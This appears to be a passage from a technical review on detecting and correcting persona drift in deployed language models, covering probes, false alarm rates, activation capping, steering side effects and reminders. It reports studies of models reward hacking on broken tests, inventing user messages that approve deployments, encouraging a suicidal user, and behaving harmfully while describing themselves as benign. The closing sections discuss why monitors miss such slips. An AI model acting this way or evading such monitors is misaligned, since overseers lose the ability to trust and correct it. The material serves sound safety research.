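The probe's arithmetic is negligible. It needs about 690,000 operations per token, while Beam needs roughly 46 billion, at two for each of the 23 billion parameters it uses. Much of the delay must therefore come from scheduling the probe and holding back tokens until their scores arrive. By the same count, Kimi K3 needs about 208 billion operations for each token it reads afresh, more than four times as many as Beam, the model it is monitoring.

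These measurements apply almost directly to detecting persona slips, because a probe of the same size takes the same time to run whatever it has learned to detect. Projecting onto the Assistant Axis would need even less arithmetic than this probe, but it could cause about the same delay if the software held back each token until it was scored.

Nautilus Compass, a text-only monitor, took about 164 milliseconds to compare a message with 60 anchors on a computer without a GPU. The plugin's total work before each message took about 1.8 seconds, which is tolerable once per turn but much too slow for every token.

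### Probes in production

Google DeepMind has deployed probes for cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed this work. They tested probes only on the user's input and did not test whether a probe could interrupt an answer partway through. A research digest, *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), reports that both Google DeepMind and Anthropic run cascades with a probe as the first stage.

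*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, earlier work at Anthropic by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that linear probes detected jailbreaks about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation. A detector made by retraining only the model's final layer outperformed both the probes and a separate classifier a quarter of the model's size.

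Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that reading a model's output and written reasoning may become a less effective way to monitor it as more of its thinking happens internally. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This gives Anthropic another reason to look inside its models. The problem matters more for a model that has adopted another character's aims while still sounding like the Assistant than for one that continues a document, because the document is there to read.

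Anthropic already runs production monitors that use tools for translating a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey says these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

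## False alarms and what they cost

If slips are rare, even an accurate monitor will be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that a service handles 10 million conversations and that 1 in 10,000 contains a slip. That makes 1,000 conversations with slips and 9,999,000 without. A monitor that catches 90% of the slips, with a false positive rate of 1% per conversation, raises

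1,000 × 0.90 = 900 true alarms and
9,999,000 × 0.01 = 99,990 false alarms.

Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 900 / 100,890, or about 0.9%. If a share π of conversations contain slips, and the monitor has a true positive rate T and a false positive rate F, then

precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

Catching every slip would raise the precision in this example to only 1.0%. Reducing false alarms helps far more. Half of the alarms would be correct if the monitor raised only 900 false ones, a false positive rate of 900 / 9,999,000, or about 0.009%.

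Some deployed monitors come within a factor of ten of that. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that looks for dangerous weapons information and flags 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. A slip monitor with a false positive rate of 0.05% per conversation would raise about 5,000 false alarms in the example, and its precision would be 15%.

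People tend to overlook how much the rarity of an event matters, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) took rarity into account when testing whether language models could predict unethical behaviour before it happened. It assumed that 8% of cases were bad. To count as informative, a monitor had to miss at most 25% of them and have a precision of at least 70%. With so many bad cases, a false positive rate of 2.8% would have been low enough to reach that precision. None of the models met both conditions.

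Precision measured where failures are common is a poor guide to precision in traffic where they are rare. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested a detector for agents that wrongly report success. When it flagged 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false reports, and half of its alarms were correct. Those figures imply that about 7% of the runs contained a false report, and that the detector flagged about 5% of the runs without one. If its error rates stayed the same but only one run in 10,000 contained a false report, its precision would be about 0.13%.

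The example's slip rate of 1 in 10,000 is a guess. At 1 in 100, the same monitor would have a precision of 48%. A developer could therefore start by monitoring the kinds of use where slips seem to cluster, such as unattended agent loops, instead of applying one alarm to all traffic.

### Requests that look like slips

Some normal conversations are much more likely than others to set off a false alarm. In their work on cyberattacks, Kramár and colleagues measured false alarms separately for ordinary requests and for harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how a past data breach happened. Their chosen probe flagged 0.7% of the ordinary requests and 6.7% of the look-alikes. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, flagged 0.3% of the ordinary requests and 14.1% of the look-alikes. If look-alikes made up 5% of traffic, they would account for a third of the probe's false alarms.

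Slips have look-alikes too:

| What the user asked for | Slip it resembles | Signals that might misfire |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Persona drift | Assistant Axis, role-play features |
| Fiction | Persona drift or base-model-like generation | Assistant Axis, role-play features, missing Assistant habits |
| A quoted document | Base-model-like generation | Log-likelihood ratio, text classifiers |
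| A continuation of raw text | Base-model-like generation | Almost any signal of document continuation |
| Emotional support | Persona drift | Assistant Axis |

Quotation can cause false alarms in a monitor that uses the log-likelihood ratio between a chat model and its base model. When the chat model reads a file back to the user, the base model also has the file in its context and predicts nearly the same tokens. The ratio therefore stays close to zero, which is also the expected sign of a slip.

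Raw text completion is even harder. A user might paste the first half of an article and ask the model to continue it without introduction or comment. The correct output is what a base model would write, so a monitor that reads only the output cannot tell it from a slip.

False alarms and missed detections both do the most harm in emotional support conversations, which can look like a slip out of persona even when they aren't. In tests by Lu and colleagues, one message that lowered the Assistant Axis score was about a pottery class where the user's hands shook badly. Interrupting a warm reply to that user could do harm. But Llama encouraged a suicidal user in a conversation about distress, so a developer can't exempt such conversations from monitoring.

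### Taking the request into account

Most of these cases are easy to tell apart if the monitor knows what the user asked for. Cunningham and colleagues use an "exchange classifier", which judges the reply together with the request. They introduced it because some attackers had the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which made the reply look harmless by itself. A slip monitor also needs to see the request, because a page of a ghost's dialogue looks odd by itself but is normal if the user asked for it. Their experiments show that the exchange classifier is harder to evade, but they don't measure how much seeing the request reduces false alarms.

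A monitor can predict the activation score from the user's latest message and subtract that prediction from the actual score. In the simulated conversations of Lu and colleagues, this would have reduced the standard deviation of Assistant Axis scores by 31% to 52%. Suppose the predicted score is 12 for a gloomy monologue the user requested and 20 for a bug fix. If both replies score 11, an alarm on large differences would flag only the bug fix. On real traffic, the prediction would probably be less accurate and the benefit smaller.

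The latest message doesn't always show whether a persona was requested, since a user may ask for a pirate at the beginning of a conversation and then discuss the weather for thirty turns. The monitor would have to keep track of the original request, including one in the developer's system message, until someone withdraws it. It should also limit what the request excuses. Asking for a pirate explains the pirate's voice, but not the model inventing a user message that approves a deployment.

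The monitor should count text as a request only if it really came from the user or the developer. If the monitor trusted the role labels in the transcript, a model could write "Now answer as a pirate" in the user's voice, and the monitor would treat the change of persona as requested.

A detector can also raise false alarms when it mistakes who wrote a message. Nautilus Compass, the plugin that compares messages with example sentences, received tool notifications, monitor output and session reminders from the coding software through the same channel as the user's prompts. Words in them such as "ephemeral" and "timeout" resembled some of the plugin's negative examples, so it raised alerts about messages no user had written.

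Wang added a filter that recognises the software's markers and skips the drift calculation for those messages. The filter was easy to add and required no change to the detector. Wang estimated that it removed 80% of the false alerts, but the estimate comes from Wang's own sessions and the plugin had few other users, so the figure might be very different for another agent. In the opening example, removing 80% of the false alarms without losing any true ones would raise precision from 0.9% to 4.3%.

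### Why a capping floor makes a poor alarm

Activation capping raises only those projections on the Assistant Axis that are below a floor. Lu and colleagues tried four floors, taken from percentiles of the projections in 912,000 default and role-played responses, and chose the one with the best trade-off between reducing harmful answers and preserving benchmark performance. That floor is close to the average projection for Assistant responses, so an alarm set there would flag about half of normal replies.

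A floor near the average can work for capping because the correction is larger for activations that fall further below it. With a floor of 20, an activation at 19.5 moves by 0.5, while one at 5 moves by 15. An alarm with the same threshold would flag both in the same way. If scores for normal responses followed a bell curve with an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 2, an alarm at 13.8 would flag about 0.1% of those responses, and one at 12.5 about 0.009%. Real scores may have more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, so the developer should count how many normal responses fall below a threshold instead of relying on these estimates.

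### Users who write in other languages

Using the floor as an alarm would be especially unfair to people who don't write in English. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (November 2026), Yoo, Rozen and Harris extracted a separate Assistant Axis from Qwen3-32B in each of 31 languages, using 30 of the original roles and 50 of the original questions, translated by GPT-5.6 Sol.

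The cosine similarity between the English axis and the others ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with an average of 0.743. Sampling noise doesn't explain the low values, because two separate runs in English had a similarity of 0.969 and two in Swahili had 0.886. The researchers grouped the languages by their share of pages in Common Crawl, a large archive of web text:

| Share of web pages | Languages | Average similarity to the English axis |
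|---|---|---|
| Over 1% | 11 | 0.846 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 0.777 |
| Under 0.1% | 9 | 0.577 |

Chinese is an exception. It has one of the largest shares of web pages, but its similarity is only 0.621.

Yoo and colleagues then projected the model's average default response in each language onto the English axis and compared it with the floor used for capping in English. The English average was above the floor, but the averages for all 30 other languages were below it, and the gap tended to be larger for languages with less web text. In every case, the model was answering in its default persona, with no system prompt or assigned role.

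If the monitor used that floor as its alarm threshold, a typical normal reply in German, Hindi or Swahili would trigger it. If scores in each language are roughly symmetric about their average, the monitor would flag more than half of normal replies in each of the 30 languages. People who use those languages would have more of their conversations read, altered or stopped, even though the model behaved no differently with them.

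An overall false positive rate can hide a much higher rate in a small group of conversations. Suppose 95% of conversations are in English, with a false positive rate of 0.5%, and 5% are in other languages, with a rate of 40%. The overall rate would be about 2.5%, which looks tolerable, but about four out of five false alarms would come from the non-English conversations.

Giving each language its own threshold on the English axis would even out the false alarms, but the monitor would still be worse at detecting slips in some languages than in others. A 10-unit shift along the Swahili axis appears as only 3.8 units on the English axis, compared with 9.1 for Spanish. The axes are also shorter in languages with less web text, so the default Assistant and the role-played characters are closer together. A fair monitor would therefore need a separate axis and threshold for each language, tested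 on normal replies in that language.

The similarities and default positions followed the same trend in Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, though more weakly in Llama. The comparison with the capping floor covers only Qwen. No native speakers checked the translations, and the language model that judged the role-play in every language may have been less accurate in some than in others. Even with these two problems, it would still be unsafe to use an English threshold in another language without testing it.

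### What each response costs

How many false alarms a developer can accept depends on what happens after an alarm. Let B be the benefit of responding to a real slip and C the harm done by the same response to a normal conversation. If p is the precision, responding does more good than harm when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C).

In the opening example, p is about 0.9%, so responding to an alarm is worthwhile only if the harm from a false alarm is less than 1/111 of the benefit from a true one.

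A log entry comes closest to meeting that condition. The user notices nothing, although someone may later read a private conversation. The main burden is reviewers' time. At three minutes each, reviewing the 100,890 alarms would take about 5,000 hours, or 5.6 hours for every slip found. Filtering the alarms first reduces this work, but reviewers still see false alarms. *ADR* (2026) describes a security monitor for company AI agents. After automated screening, the monitor sent sessions to human analysts, who judged 49% of these alerts to be false positives. Many of those were complicated but harmless sessions involving large codebases. Another 17% of the alerts were accurate, but the activity was not malicious and came mostly from the company's own security testers.

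A second check uses compute and may add a short delay. In one version of the system built by Cunningham and colleagues, a small classifier reads everything and passes about 10% of traffic to a larger one that uses three times as much compute. Together they use less than half the compute of running the larger classifier on everything. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) proposes a similar second check for persona drift, in which each reply is compared with a reference reply in the intended persona and a large difference leads to further review instead of a block.

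Suppose a second check in the opening example kept 90% of the real slips and rejected 99% of the false alarms. That would leave 810 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, for a precision of 45%. But if ghost stories and requested monologues confuse both checks, the second may reject far fewer false alarms. If it rejected 90% of them, precision would be only 7.5%. The second check should therefore use different information from the first, such as the text of the request.

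Steering every flagged answer is riskier, because it can make a good answer worse. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) measured a similar harm in reasoning tasks, where software inserts a tag after a suspicious step to make the model reconsider. Inserting the tag when Llama 3.1 8B's reasoning was correct spoiled 13% of the answers in one mode and 23% in another. For the tags to help overall, the monitor's precision had to be at least 56% or 59%, depending on the mode. Another model could benefit even if more than 70% of the alarms were wrong. Developers could calculate a break-even precision for activation steering in the same way, although it works differently from these tags.

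Steering also affects behaviour that the developer didn't intend to change. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found that these side effects are systematic and very uneven. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, chose steering settings for four models and seven behaviours that kept the loss of capability within a set limit, then tested them on new data. Only 37.5% of the settings still improved the behaviour and stayed within the limit when it was one percentage point, compared with 72.7% when it was three points.

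Both results concern methods that change every activation by adding a vector. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) argues that capping should have fewer side effects because it changes only the activations that cross a threshold. This advantage shrinks if many normal replies cross the threshold, as they would if a floor set on English replies were applied to Swahili ones.

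A false alarm does the most harm when the system responds by stopping the conversation. A distressed user may feel rejected, and an agent may leave a task half finished. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with strict safeguards against misuse, but reduced this harm by passing flagged queries to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. It said at release that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

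Anthropic went further with biology and at first blocked almost all queries about it. It expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. Few persona slips could do that much damage, so the same policy is harder to justify for a monitor that looks for flattery or stray web text. For an agent, the developer can often choose a milder response than stopping it, such as pausing one risky command until the user approves it through a separate button.

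A monitor with several possible responses needs several thresholds. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that a single cutoff merges the decision to have a human review an agent with the decision to take it offline. A monitor can use a low threshold for logging and a much higher one for interrupting a user.

### Setting and rechecking a threshold

A false positive rate is hard to verify when it has to be very low. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives a minimum sample size. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the highest score found in m normal conversations. The true false positive rate can exceed a limit α only if all m scores happened to miss the top α of the distribution, which has a probability of at most (1 − α)^m. To be 95% confident, the developer needs

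(1 − α)^m ≤ 0.05, or m ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α).

For a limit of 5%, that means 59 conversations, and for the 0.009% in the opening example, about 33,300. The conversations must be independent, so thousands of replies from a few long ones aren't enough. Because this threshold is higher than every normal score in the sample, it may catch very few slips. A larger sample lets the developer choose a lower threshold with the same confidence.

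In Gao's tests, thresholds that looked safe often failed on new cases. In one test, agents read malicious instructions in a tool's output. Gao used 100 normal cases to set thresholds for a false alarm rate of at most 10%, but on new tasks the rate was 18.7% for an activation probe and 20% for a probe combined with text features. If both sets of cases had come from the same distribution, the activation probe would have done this badly less than 0.2% of the time. Another probe had an AUC of 0.92 in the same test, but at its threshold for a 5% false alarm rate it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instructions. A good AUC therefore doesn't show that a monitor works at the low false alarm rate it will need.

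For slips, a developer could set a threshold as follows:

1. Choose the response and the unit before looking at scores. If reviewers can read 1,000 false alarms from 10 million conversations, the limit is 0.01% per conversation. A rate measured per token or per reply won't do, because errors accumulate over a conversation.
2. Collect independent normal conversations from real traffic that played no part in training the monitor. Label their language and type of use, and add extra examples of role-play, fiction, quotation, text completion and emotional support.
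3. Calculate the scores exactly as the live monitor will. An average over 20 tokens varies more than one over 200, so a threshold set on long passages will cause too many alarms on short ones.
4. Set the threshold, then check the false positive rate for each language and type of use. Set separate thresholds where the rates differ substantially.
5. Measure how many known slips the monitor catches at that threshold. If it catches too few, improve the signal or choose a milder response that allows more false alarms.
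6. Run the monitor on live traffic without acting on its alarms, as Cunningham and colleagues did, and compare the results with the limit.

Some developers minimise a weighted sum of errors instead of setting a limit. The weights must then reflect how rare slips are. Kramár and colleagues gave the false positive rate on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, the miss rate a weight of 5 and the false positive rate on look-alikes a weight of 2. If 1 in 10,000 conversations contained a slip, the first two weights would mean treating one missed slip as about 1,000 times as bad as one false alarm. The low weight for look-alikes may suit questions about hacking, but would be a poor choice for slips if the look-alikes include people asking for emotional support.

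The developer should repeat the checks whenever the model, the system prompt or the mix of users changes. Reviewing a random sample of alarms shows whether precision has fallen, and reviewing some unflagged conversations can reveal slips the monitor missed. False alarms can also serve as training examples of normal behaviour.

Nautilus Compass has a feedback loop of this kind. Each false alert multiplies the weight of the example that triggered it by 0.7, and each correct one multiplies it by 1.1, so an example keeps its weight only if about four in five of its alerts are correct. The software adopts the new weights and examples only if they improve the AUC by more than 0.005. For a monitor of rare slips, the detection rate at the chosen false positive limit would be a better test. In one of Gao's experiments, a change in training lowered the AUC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised the detection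 rate at a 10% limit from 78% to 81%.

Rechecking can change a policy considerably. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that by August 2026 Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still blocking dual-use work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

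## Steering the model back after an alarm

When a monitor's alarms are reliable enough to act on, the software can respond to a slip by altering the model's activations while the model writes, which is called steering. It can instead change the conversation, for example by reminding the model of its role or deleting what it wrote.

### From steering to activation capping

The simplest way to steer is to add a fixed multiple of a direction to the activation at every token:

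h ← h + s·v.

If v has length 1, this raises the projection onto v by s. Steering with the Assistant Axis as v made models much less willing to play harmful characters. But it shifts the activations at every token equally, including those that were already normal.

Activation capping, which Lu and colleagues introduced, pushes only the activations that fall short of a floor τ:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0).

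Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and τ is 5. An activation of (4, 7) has a projection of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 7 = 8. The smaller of 8 − 5 and 0 is 0, so the activation stays as it is. An activation of (5, 0) has a projection of 3. The smaller of 3 − 5 and 0 is −2, so

h ← (5, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6.2, 1.6),

which has a projection of 0.6 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 5, exactly the floor. Steering with s = 2 would have changed the second activation in the same way, but it would also have moved the first from 8 to 10.

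Capping needs no separate alarm, because comparing the projection with τ determines both whether to intervene and how strongly. A developer could still choose to turn it on only after an alarm.

Capping changes an activation only along the Assistant axis. In the earlier example, an angel at (2, 9) and a demon at (2, −9) had the same Assistant score and differed only in benevolence. A floor of 6 would move them to (6, 9) and (6, −9), leaving their benevolence scores unchanged. Capping can make the demon's answers kinder only if later layers turn a more Assistant-like activation into kinder text.

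### How well capping worked

Lu and colleagues had to cap several neighbouring layers at once to get a useful effect. Their best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They set the floor at the 25th percentile of projections, close to the Assistant's average.

With these settings, the models gave nearly 60% fewer harmful answers to prompts that told them to play a harmful character. Without capping, 65% to 89% of the answers were harmful, so roughly 26% to 35% would still be harmful with it.

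Capping preserved scores on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, school maths and emotional intelligence, and some settings raised them slightly. Lu and colleagues included the emotional intelligence benchmark because they suspected that capping might weaken a model's "soft skills". But they chose the settings by their results on these same prompts and benchmarks, so capping might do less well on new ones.

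None of the four benchmarks tests user-requested fiction or role-play, where capping seems most likely to do damage. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives some reason for concern, although it intervened during fine-tuning, not at runtime. Constraining a persona-related structure in the weights reduced broad misalignment, but it also cut a measure of the model's ability to portray a capable bad author on request from 9.31 to 3.50. With a random constraint of the same strength, the measure was 9.56.

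Lu and colleagues also reran their case studies with capping on and the same user messages. Qwen hedged instead of endorsing a user's theory of machine consciousness, and it gently encouraged an increasingly isolated user to connect with other people. Llama treated suicidal remarks as signs of serious distress. Qwen still agreed to play a broker of inside information, but it refused the unethical requests or suggested ethical alternatives. These are a few selected conversations, and real users would have replied differently to the new answers.

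Capping was on from the start of these replays, so they are better evidence of prevention than of recovery. After an alarm, the conversation already contains drifted replies. The model also reuses stored results from earlier tokens, and these would still come from the uncapped model unless the software reprocessed the whole conversation with capping on. No published test seems to have started capping only after an alarm.

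### When the score recovers but the behaviour doesn't

Ding and colleagues tried steering Qwen 3 32B back toward its assistant persona after a long coding session. They measured how far its projection on the Assistant Axis had fallen from its value in a fresh context, then added 0.5, 1 or 1.5 times that difference at layer 32. The projection recovered smoothly, but the answers did not become more assistant-like. If anything, the judge's scores fell slightly as the projection rose.

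A monitor that reads the same direction at the same layer would have reported a successful repair, because the researchers had raised the projection by adding to it. The projection was therefore no longer evidence about the model's behaviour. Checking a repair requires a different signal, such as a judge's assessment of the text.

When layers 46 to 53 are capped, a reading at layer 32 is still a useful internal check. Each layer builds on the ones below it, so capping the later layers can't directly alter that reading. It can change the reading only by changing the text the model writes. Lu and colleagues took their readings at the middle layer, and when they replayed the broker conversation with capping, the score no longer dropped.

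Capping can also fail to change behaviour. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on synthetic documents about people who use AI chatbots. In one set of documents, most users wanted to exploit others, and in another, most wanted to help others. All the fine-tuned models moved away from the original along the Assistant Axis, and the one trained on documents about exploitative users moved furthest.

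The researchers then applied the cap that Lu and colleagues had released for layers 46 to 53. The models' stated beliefs about users did not change, and their behaviour changed little in a trust game, in which a model decides how much of $10 to send to another player, who receives triple the amount and may return some of it. The low projection accompanied the distrust but doesn't seem to have caused it. This is weak evidence about drift within a conversation, because fine-tuning had changed the models' weights. But it does show that a low score followed by bad behaviour doesn't establish that raising the score will help.

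Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, found a similar gap for factual errors. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a trivia question wrongly, with AUCs between 0.58 and 0.73 across seven models. They then steered each model along a direction derived from its probe, at six strengths. None of the 42 combinations of model and strength corrected any wrong answers.

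This is a narrow test of steering. Roy and colleagues changed one layer at one position, just before the answer began, whereas Lu and colleagues needed to cap activations in many layers at every token. Six of the seven models Roy and colleagues tested were base models, and none had more than seven billion parameters. Steering also can't supply a fact that a model never learned, while a chat model that has drifted presumably still has its Assistant persona. Even so, a probe's direction may not work for steering, and this applies to the role probes that Ye and colleagues trained.

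### Side effects

Steering can change a model's other behavior even when its benchmark scores barely move. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) audited a method that adds a persona vector while a model is being fine-tuned, so that the model has less need to learn the trait. General-knowledge scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as they changed the steering strength, but safety changed far more. With a hallucination vector, the success rate of harmful requests to Qwen2.5-7B fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, although the model still hallucinated in most of its answers.

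Other side effects were unwelcome. With a sycophancy vector, Qwen2.5-14B complied with 59% of the unsafe prompts in one test, up from 42%, though it did better on another safety benchmark. Tang and colleagues did not run these safety tests on runtime steering. They did check whether it left the text coherent. It usually did, but in one case with Llama, coherence fell to 40% at the highest strength.

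*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* tested runtime steering much more broadly, steering three models towards about 50 behaviours each and using another model to score the answers for 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a significant side effect, typically 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Steering in random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points.

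Developers can't reliably predict these side effects from the cosine similarity between two steering directions, which explained at most 19% of the variation. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't show that the effect often depends on which of the two traits is steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, while steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Steering towards the Assistant could also make answers longer, blander or more hesitant, so a developer should measure such traits directly.

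Capping should disturb normal text less than constantly adding a vector, but it isn't always more effective. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* compared several methods on a model that sometimes cheated to pass deliberately broken coding tests. Without intervention, the model cheated on 27% of the problems. Capping a cheating direction reduced this to 3% or less without significantly changing the model's ability to solve the original problems. Constantly adding a specially trained vector reduced it to 0%.

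In that study, the cap lowered projections that rose too high. The researchers also tried raising projections that were too low, as capping on the Assistant Axis does, but this tended to work less well. A set of rules in the prompt reduced cheating to 2% without steering, although the researchers expect such rules to become less effective in long sessions.

### Reminding the model of its role

Ding and colleagues tested a reminder in long sessions, where one might expect it to fail. The reminder, called the A-anchor, adds an exchange of about 78 tokens to the conversation. One message tells the model that it is an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences, no continuity between sessions and no opinions about its relationship with the user. Another asks for shell commands without any introduction and gives an example. A scripted acknowledgement follows each message.

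The reminder raised nearly all of the 23 models close to the top of the scale. To find out why it worked, the researchers compared it with other insertions in ten sessions with Claude Sonnet 5:

| What the software inserted | Average score (0 = drifted, 3 = fully assistant-like) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| An unrelated exchange of the same shape (three versions) | 1.90 to 2.16 |
| The A-anchor, once | 2.91 |
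| The same instructions, at the start and again just before the question | 2.99 |

Repeating the instructions worked as well as the A-anchor, so the anchor's particular form doesn't seem to be essential. The anchor's advantage is that its effect lasts after a single insertion. In a test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the scores had not declined after 20 further exchanges.

The near-perfect scores probably overstate the repair, because the reminder nearly contains the answers to the test. According to the reminder, the model has no aesthetic preferences, and the test questions include which programming language is its favourite and what kind of code it finds most beautiful. A model could follow the reminder on those questions without otherwise changing its manner. With the identity message alone, the model's answers to those questions recovered, but it followed the single-command format only about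 30% of the time.

The reminder raised compliance from 82.1% to 90.2% on four output formats that it didn't mention. An unrelated exchange about unit conversions raised it to 89.4%, so any short, orderly exchange may be enough to repair formatting.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) studied a different kind of persona loss, in which models playing students with ADHD gradually stopped showing the symptoms. Across 1,200 conversations, repeating the full description of the student slowed the decline by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22% to 27%. The most effective method, which slowed the decline by 87%, used a second model to compare recent messages with the intended behaviour and write a specific correction.

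The second model wrote its corrections from the same symptom ratings the researchers used to measure success, so the 87% has some of the same weakness as the A-anchor's scores. But the result suggests that an alarm should include a description of what went wrong. For example, "Stop agreeing with claims you doubted earlier" gives a flattering model more specific guidance than "remember that you are an assistant".

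Leins and colleagues found that sending reminders only after detecting drift worked no better overall than sending them on a schedule. But drift was so common in their conversations that the short reminder was typically triggered at all five opportunities. Where slips are rare, scheduled reminders would interrupt many normal conversations, so an alarm would be more useful.

Ordinary tasks can also bring a model back without any reminder. In the broker conversation, requests for explanations gradually returned Qwen to the Assistant range. The unit conversions that Ding and colleagues inserted had a similar but smaller effect. When the score falls, a product could suggest a concrete next step, such as drawing up a checklist. That might suit a discussion of machine consciousness, but it could seem cold to someone in distress.

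### Regenerating the answer or ending the turn

Deleting a bad answer and generating another works best when the slip was partly due to chance. Late in the broker conversation, for example, Qwen refused a harmful request in only half of the reruns. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of failing, three attempts would all fail 12.5% of the time, compared with 86% if each had a 95% chance of failing. When a second attempt slips in the same way, the software should change the context before trying again.

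When the model invents a user message, the natural response is to end the turn. The software deletes the message, adds the end-of-turn token and waits for the real user. If it stopped the model but left the message in place, the model could treat any approval in it as genuine on its next turn.

The software has to delete everything from the start of the slip, which comes before the alarm. A stray role marker shows exactly where to cut. With a CUSUM monitor, the usual estimate of the start is the last token at which the running total was zero. The software should also cancel any commands that came from the deleted text. Silently removing text the user has already seen would be confusing, so a short notice would be better.

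### When there is no character to correct

Steering towards the Assistant is poorly suited to a model that has started generating text like a base model. If the model is continuing a page of careers advice, its score may already be above the floor, so capping would do nothing. If it is continuing a ghost story, its score may be below the floor, but raising the score might only change who is speaking, as it did in the base models that Lu and colleagues steered.

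Suppressing a role-play feature, as Danilov and colleagues did, might work better for fiction. But they tried it on a story that a user had requested, so it may not stop a model that has started one unprompted.

A reminder could fail too. If the software adds "You are an AI assistant" to the end of a notebook, the model may treat it as another line of the notebook. A reminder in a new, properly formatted user turn is more likely to work because the turn restores the chat format.

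Deleting the document and starting the answer again is more direct. No published study seems to have compared ways of doing this, but what is known about the causes suggests an order:

1. Stop the model, cut the text back to where the slip began and cancel any pending actions.
2. Check that the prompt uses the right chat template. If the template is missing or damaged, another attempt will probably fail in the same way.
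3. Remove anything in the input that could have caused the slip, such as a long run of repeated tokens.
4. Generate the answer again, if necessary starting it with a few fixed words such as "Here is the summary you asked for". Base and chat models tend to differ most at the start of an answer, so the opening may be where help matters most.
5. If the model slips again, end the turn with an error message and continue in a fresh context.

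A model that keeps slipping probably needs more training. After fine-tuning on documents, some of the models Kumar and colleagues tested produced document-style text mid-simulation. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning on tool use reduced format failures but did not eliminate them.

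## Slips that monitors miss and attempts to evade them

Software can repair a slip only if a monitor detects it. A monitor may miss a slip because its signal doesn't measure that kind of slip, because conditions have changed since calibration, or because someone is trying to avoid detection. Developers need to know which cause applies, since a new threshold won't help if the signal doesn't measure that kind of slip.

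### Bad behaviour without leaving the persona

Persona monitors detect departures from the Assistant, so they can miss bad behaviour when the Assistant's own character has changed. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models on third-person stories about human characters and found that the characters' traits could transfer to the Assistant. If a developer calibrated a monitor on replies from such a model, the new traits would count as normal.

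A model can also behave badly while describing itself as well behaved. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful examples. They showed each resulting model descriptions of two AI systems, one with good aims and one with bad aims, and asked which it resembled. Models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the bad system at least 96% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the good system every time. But when these last three models answered 350 test questions ten times each, they gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively.

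A monitor that relied on this question would have passed all three models. In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues also found that the activation directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly at right angles, so a projection onto one is of little use for predicting the other. They didn't measure the Assistant Axis, and these models might still have had unusual scores on it. But a developer can't rely on that, and so needs a separate check for harmful content.

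### Slips off the measured direction

A model can take on another character while keeping many of the Assistant's usual features, as happened during role-play in tests by Danilov and colleagues. A monitor that checked only for those features might therefore detect an unrequested story but miss a change of character.

A model that generates text like a base model can look normal for a different reason. Marks and colleagues describe sending Claude Opus 4.5 a message containing only the word "prompt" in curly brackets. The model continued a Python script for calling Anthropic's service, apparently because it treated the whole conversation as part of the code. Such a script might get a normal score on the Assistant Axis, as a technical manual might.

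Some slips may not lie along any single direction. Suppose normal replies average 0 on some internal measurement, while slips come in two equally common forms, at −3 and +3. The average slip is also 0, so a vector computed as a difference of averages would be zero. A linear probe would fail too, because no single threshold separates both forms from the normal replies. Measuring the distance from 0 would catch both. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which used linear probes to detect reasoning errors, acknowledges that such probes work only when the signal is linearly separable. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), models' rhetoric and strategy sometimes diverged, which is a reason to monitor what an agent does as well as how it sounds.

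### Goals outside the persona

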